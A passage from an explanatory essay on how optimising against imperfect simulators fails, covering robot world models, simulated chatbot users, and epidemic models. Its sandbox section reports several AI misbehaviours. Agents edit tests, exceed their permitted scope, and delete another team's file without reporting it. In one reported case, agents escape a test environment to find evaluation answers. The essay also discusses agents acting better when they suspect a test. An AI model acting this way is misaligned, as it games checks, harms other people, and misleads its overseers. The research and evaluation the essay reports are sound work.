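A larger dataset did not solve the problem. Singh generated 6 million steps in the physics engine, some of them with heavy noise or random motion, and trained new simulators on them. One predicted held-out motion better than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when Singh ran the developers' policy inside it, the policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes, compared with none inside the released model. Singh attributes part of this failure to avoidable design mistakes, including too little training, so the result is weak evidence against large datasets in general.

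The most surprising result came when Singh made small changes to the released model, fine-tuning it on data from the physics engine in which the policies would later have to walk. All 18 of the fine-tuned copies that Singh tested predicted that engine's motion better than the original at 1 and 8 steps ahead, but 13 gave policies that failed to walk. These 13 included the three copies with the lowest error at 1 step and the three with the lowest error at 8 steps. At the original learning rate, 20 training updates were enough to cause the failure to walk.

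Only two of the 18 copies became more accurate at 100 steps, the length of an imagined episode, so part of the explanation may be that improving short-range accuracy made long-range accuracy worse. But error at 100 steps did not clearly predict which copies would work either, and Singh doesn't claim to know why the others failed. Singh searched for the point where policies stop walking, so many of the tested copies were close to it, and 13 in 18 is not a general failure rate for fine-tuning.

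The audit also tested a disagreement penalty. The released model makes five predictions at each step, and the spread between them serves as its uncertainty estimate. At 100 steps, the spread was good at identifying which predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error, but it greatly understated the size of the errors. The outcome fell within one predicted standard deviation only 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so 68% of the time.

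The spread of the five predictions was too small by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100. An engineer could correct a constant error by raising λ, the constant that sets the penalty's strength, but here a λ that is right for the first step is nearly five times too weak by the end of the episode. The spread is too small partly because the predictions come from networks that share 89% of their parameters, which limits how far they can disagree.

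These results cover one robot with one gait on flat ground, and nothing ran on hardware. The recording came from a simulator, and Singh built the test version of the robot by hand. Even the successful policies walked poorly compared with the developers' own. In a later round of tests, the best of them fell in 31% to 45% of episodes, while the developers' policy fell once in 80 episodes.

### Policies that transferred

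Simulation often works well for robots. Singh notes in a review of the field that engineers commonly train walking policies in physics engines and then run them on real machines. For ANYmal, engineers closed part of the gap between simulation and reality by adding a neural network that imitates the robot's motors. A follow-up to the audited world model reports policies that learned from recorded data alone, without a physics engine, and then worked on hardware. We can't tell from such reports how many attempts failed first, but walking across a real floor is a much harder test than any of the learned lockdown policies has faced.

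Feedback is probably part of the reason. A walking policy receives sensor readings from the robot's body 50 times a second, so it can correct a small error before the robot tips over. The motor network also shows how engineers can address structural misspecification once they know which mechanism is missing and can measure it separately.

An agent can also use feedback while planning. In model predictive control, it plans a short way ahead in its world model, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Beregi and colleagues' epidemic program did much the same with plans of about two weeks. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) checked whether such a planner exploits its world model. On a task where an agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright, the returns the model predicted differed only slightly from those the agent received. They think the short horizon and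 constant replanning probably explain this.

Their planner also does little searching. At each step it takes five action sequences suggested by a trained policy and improves each of them once, which requires 75 evaluations of the world model. PlaNet, an older planner in the same comparison, requires 120,000. A smaller search is less exposed to the optimizer's curse, and plans that stay close to a trained policy are less likely to reach situations missing from the model's training data. Short plans also tolerate larger errors, as the safe-horizon formula implies.

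This check covered one task, with three training runs and ten test episodes per run, and the "actual" returns came from a physics engine. In other experiments, lengthening the plan sometimes made performance worse. A short plan also needs an estimate of what happens after it ends, which can be wrong. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, an established planner's estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end.

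Governments have less to gain from short horizons. If officials judged lockdowns only by deaths over the next two weeks, they would never order one, because most of the deaths it prevents would have come later. To account for those later deaths, they would need an estimate based on the long-range epidemic model they were trying to avoid.

### Simulators trained against a policy that seeks their errors

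Another approach is to look for the simulator's exploitable errors before the agent does. In Dann and colleagues' method, a policy that seeks out such errors competes with a training program that adjusts the simulator to remove them. Written as an objective, the contest is

minimize over simulators [ the maximum over policies of | value in reality − value in the simulator | ]

Suppose one simulator misjudges nine policies by 1 point and a tenth by 20, while another misjudges all ten by 4. The first has the lower average error, 2.9 compared with 4, but the second scores better on this objective. A program can lose at most 8 points by optimizing in the second simulator, according to the bound from You and colleagues, compared with 40 in the first.

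Finding the worst policy directly would mean trying every policy in reality. Dann and colleagues prove that an easier task can replace this search. An agent acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. If values change smoothly from one situation to the next, the largest gap for any policy is at most a constant times the best score in this task. An ordinary reinforcement learning program can therefore search for the errors, and the engineer retrains the simulator on what it finds.

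In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downward. Data from random movement rarely covered the gap, so the first simulator got the wind wrong. The error-seeking method then focused its data collection there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

The method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in regions where small changes have large effects, such as the moment a foot hits the ground. On the pendulum task, error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 while average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so anyone comparing averages would have kept the standard simulator. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the standard simulator learned only from the initial data, which by design contained few examples from the sensitive regions.

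A second experiment was fairer because it gave both methods a million steps in the true environment. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator. With the error-seeking method, these policies came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while the standard method failed on three. The true environment was again a physics engine. A physical robot would have to withstand many steps under a policy that seeks out the simulator's errors.

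### Simulated users

Chatbots and customer-service agents practice on simulated users, usually a language model with instructions about what the user wants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested what an assistant learns from this practice. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to write blog posts, stories and personal statements with the trained assistants. At every turn, each person saw two assistants' answers side by side and chose the better one.

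One simulated user was a language model told only to role-play. The researchers made another by fine-tuning the same model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They also built a test simulator from a separate set of conversations and kept it out of training. AI judges gave the scores in the two middle columns, which are out of 100.

| Assistant's training partner | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the held-out user | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
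|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | n/a |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 73.0 | 50.6% |
| Model fitted to real users | 88.7 | 82.8 | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. Scores from that simulator also didn't separate the two trained assistants, although people could tell them apart. The held-out simulator ranked them correctly. Testing the XPRIZE prescriptors on predictors that the teams had never used might have revealed a similar problem.

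The held-out simulator still overstated the benefit of role-play, showing a 12-point gain that people did not notice. Both scores came from AI judges, whose preferences may differ from people's. The held-out simulator was built the same way as the more successful training partner, so it was not entirely neutral. The assistant was a small model doing writing tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for larger models or other work.

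Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied testing rather than training. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 customer-service tasks from a widely used benchmark, a role a language model normally fills. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, depending on which of 31 models played them.

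The simulated customers were too easy to serve. One of them, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and almost never sent a short one. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer order numbers and email addresses at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. They closely resemble the simulated students in the Illinois campus model, who all isolated when told to.

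A more capable language model doesn't necessarily make a more realistic simulated user. When Suh and colleagues used a stronger model for role-play, the resulting assistants did not clearly improve, whereas a larger model helped when they fitted it to real conversations. Fitting a model to real conversations doesn't guarantee realism either. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialized models, including one trained on real users' messages, and found them less lifelike than most general-purpose models. They attribute this to poor instruction-following, which matters more when the simulated customer has to stick to a detailed story about a flight booking than when it asks for help with a blog post.

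Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct the differences they had found by writing them into the simulated customer's instructions. In this small test, the correction made some habits more like people's but others less so, and overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

These errors are especially troublesome when they vary between tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. This kind of error can reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths, which a constant error could not do. The simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a developer who relied on simulated users could miss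 problems that affect those customers most.

### Agents that game their sandboxes

A coding agent in a sandbox runs real commands on real files, so errors in simulating the results of its actions are less of a problem than errors in the score. If the score is the number of automated tests passed, an agent can get a perfect score by editing the tests instead of fixing the program. This is called reward hacking, and several groups now measure how often agents do this or break rules in similar ways.

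Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity evaluations in which models search simulated computer systems for hidden strings of text. It counted a run as cheating if the model left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had instructed the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

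Cheating rates vary more widely on ordinary office and programming tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, with results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so rates differ greatly even between one company's models.

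In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan had included the other team in the scenario, so the deletion counted against the agent. In a training sandbox without that team, the same deletion would be an efficient way to free up space.

The cause of cheating is less clear than its frequency. CyberScoop reports that cheating in AISI's tests did not rise with capability, and that researchers suspect the cause is how developers train the models. Five models are too few to establish this, but Gray Swan's wide range of results also suggests it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an August 2026 Anthropic study found that models that learned to cheat during training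 went on to more serious misbehavior. If so, fixing a flawed score after training may not undo what the model learned from it.

### Where the comparison with epidemics fails

Training an agent uses a simulator far more heavily than officials use an epidemic model. The US Scenario Modeling Hub often compared four scenarios, while each of Singh's walking policies was trained on about 205 million imagined steps. Those steps aren't independent draws, so the optimizer's curse doesn't grow in proportion to their number. Still, a rare flaw that four scenarios would almost certainly miss is much easier to find in 205 million steps. In this respect, the record of epidemic modeling probably understates the danger of optimizing against an imperfect simulator.

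Developers can check their results much more easily than governments can. A government sees the real result only for the policy it adopts, whereas a robotics team can try 40 control policies in an afternoon and measure the simulator's error for each. This partly answers Ben-Haim's objection to Smith and Winkler's correction, because a developer can estimate the typical size of the error from trials of similar agents.

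The advantage shrinks when a single failure does serious harm. A team can let a test robot fall 80 times, but it can't let an agent with access to a company's servers keep deleting customer records. The developer of such an agent is in a position closer to a health ministry's, because letting the most important outcomes happen in order to observe them would do too much harm.

A simulated epidemic also can't infect anyone, whereas a sandboxed agent runs on a real computer and may be able to escape the sandbox. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

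In both fields, people respond to changes around them in ways that can make a simulator less accurate. Users change what they ask for as assistants improve, and Suh and colleagues warn that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant's behavior shifts during training. Their training simulator was built from chatbot conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. The Lucas critique applies here too, but a company with millions of current conversations can update its simulator far more easily than an epidemiologist could update a contact survey in 2020.

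Unlike a virus, an AI agent might also recognize that it is being tested. If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, its score is misleading even if the simulated tasks match real ones in every other way.

For example, suppose an agent cheats on 10% of real tasks but on only 1% of the tasks it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. The measured rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

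Running ten times as many tests would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't remove its bias. Averaging over several simulators wouldn't remove it either if they all contain the same clues. The bias could also go the other way if an agent cheats more freely because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. The epidemic models that governments used to compare policies didn't have this problem because the simulated people followed fixed rules, although real people do change their behavior when they know someone is studying them.

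### Practices that carry over

Despite these differences, developers can apply several lessons from epidemic modeling, some more fully than governments could. One is to judge a simulator by the policies it produces. Prediction error is a useful first filter, but Singh's fine-tuned copies and Suh and colleagues' role-playing user show that neither low error nor a high simulated score guarantees much. Real trials cost more, so Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

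Singh found an easier way to check a simulator, by testing whether a policy that already works in reality also works in the simulator. Across 19 versions of the world model, results on this test had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. The test resembles replaying a country's historical measures in an epidemic model. But it may only measure how far each version had moved from the original. Also, a team building its first robot has no trusted policy to run.

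Trials of policies also need a sound measure of success. Singh first scored policies in the physics engine with the reward used in training, and two simulators whose policies stood still ranked third out of nine and fourth, because a motionless robot doesn't fall. A team that builds ten simulators and keeps the one whose policy did best in a short trial will probably overrate that policy because of the optimizer's curse, so it should test the policy again before reporting its performance.

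Developers should hold out mechanisms as well as data. The usual check sets aside a random tenth of the recordings, but if the robot never falls in the recordings, it won't fall in that tenth either. A better check would include something the training data lacked. A robotics team could push the robot over, and a chatbot company could reserve all its conversations with angry customers for testing. A campus testing policy could be tried in a simulator where students who test positive go to parties. Such checks cover only the mechanisms somebody has thought of, although simulators built by outside teams may contain a few that the developer missed.

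Developers should keep collecting feedback after deployment, and not only from the scoring program used in training. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered their task at least partly unfinished in 33% of the conversations that the benchmark's program had marked as successes. They also judged 71% of the conversations it had marked as failures to be successes. A developer that monitored only the program's score would aim precisely at the wrong target, like a government holding Re at a value its model got wrong. Some of this feedback should come from randomly chosen cases, for the same reason that the Greek border system kept testing travelers it rated as low-risk.

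Releasing an agent in stages limits the damage while that feedback comes in. Each stage has to be large enough to reveal rare failures. If an agent causes a serious failure in one conversation out of 1,000, a trial of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a trial of 3,000 has about a 5% chance. Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to show. A robot's fall is obvious at once, but a deleted file may go unnoticed until another team needs it, just as infections took two weeks to show up in hospital figures.
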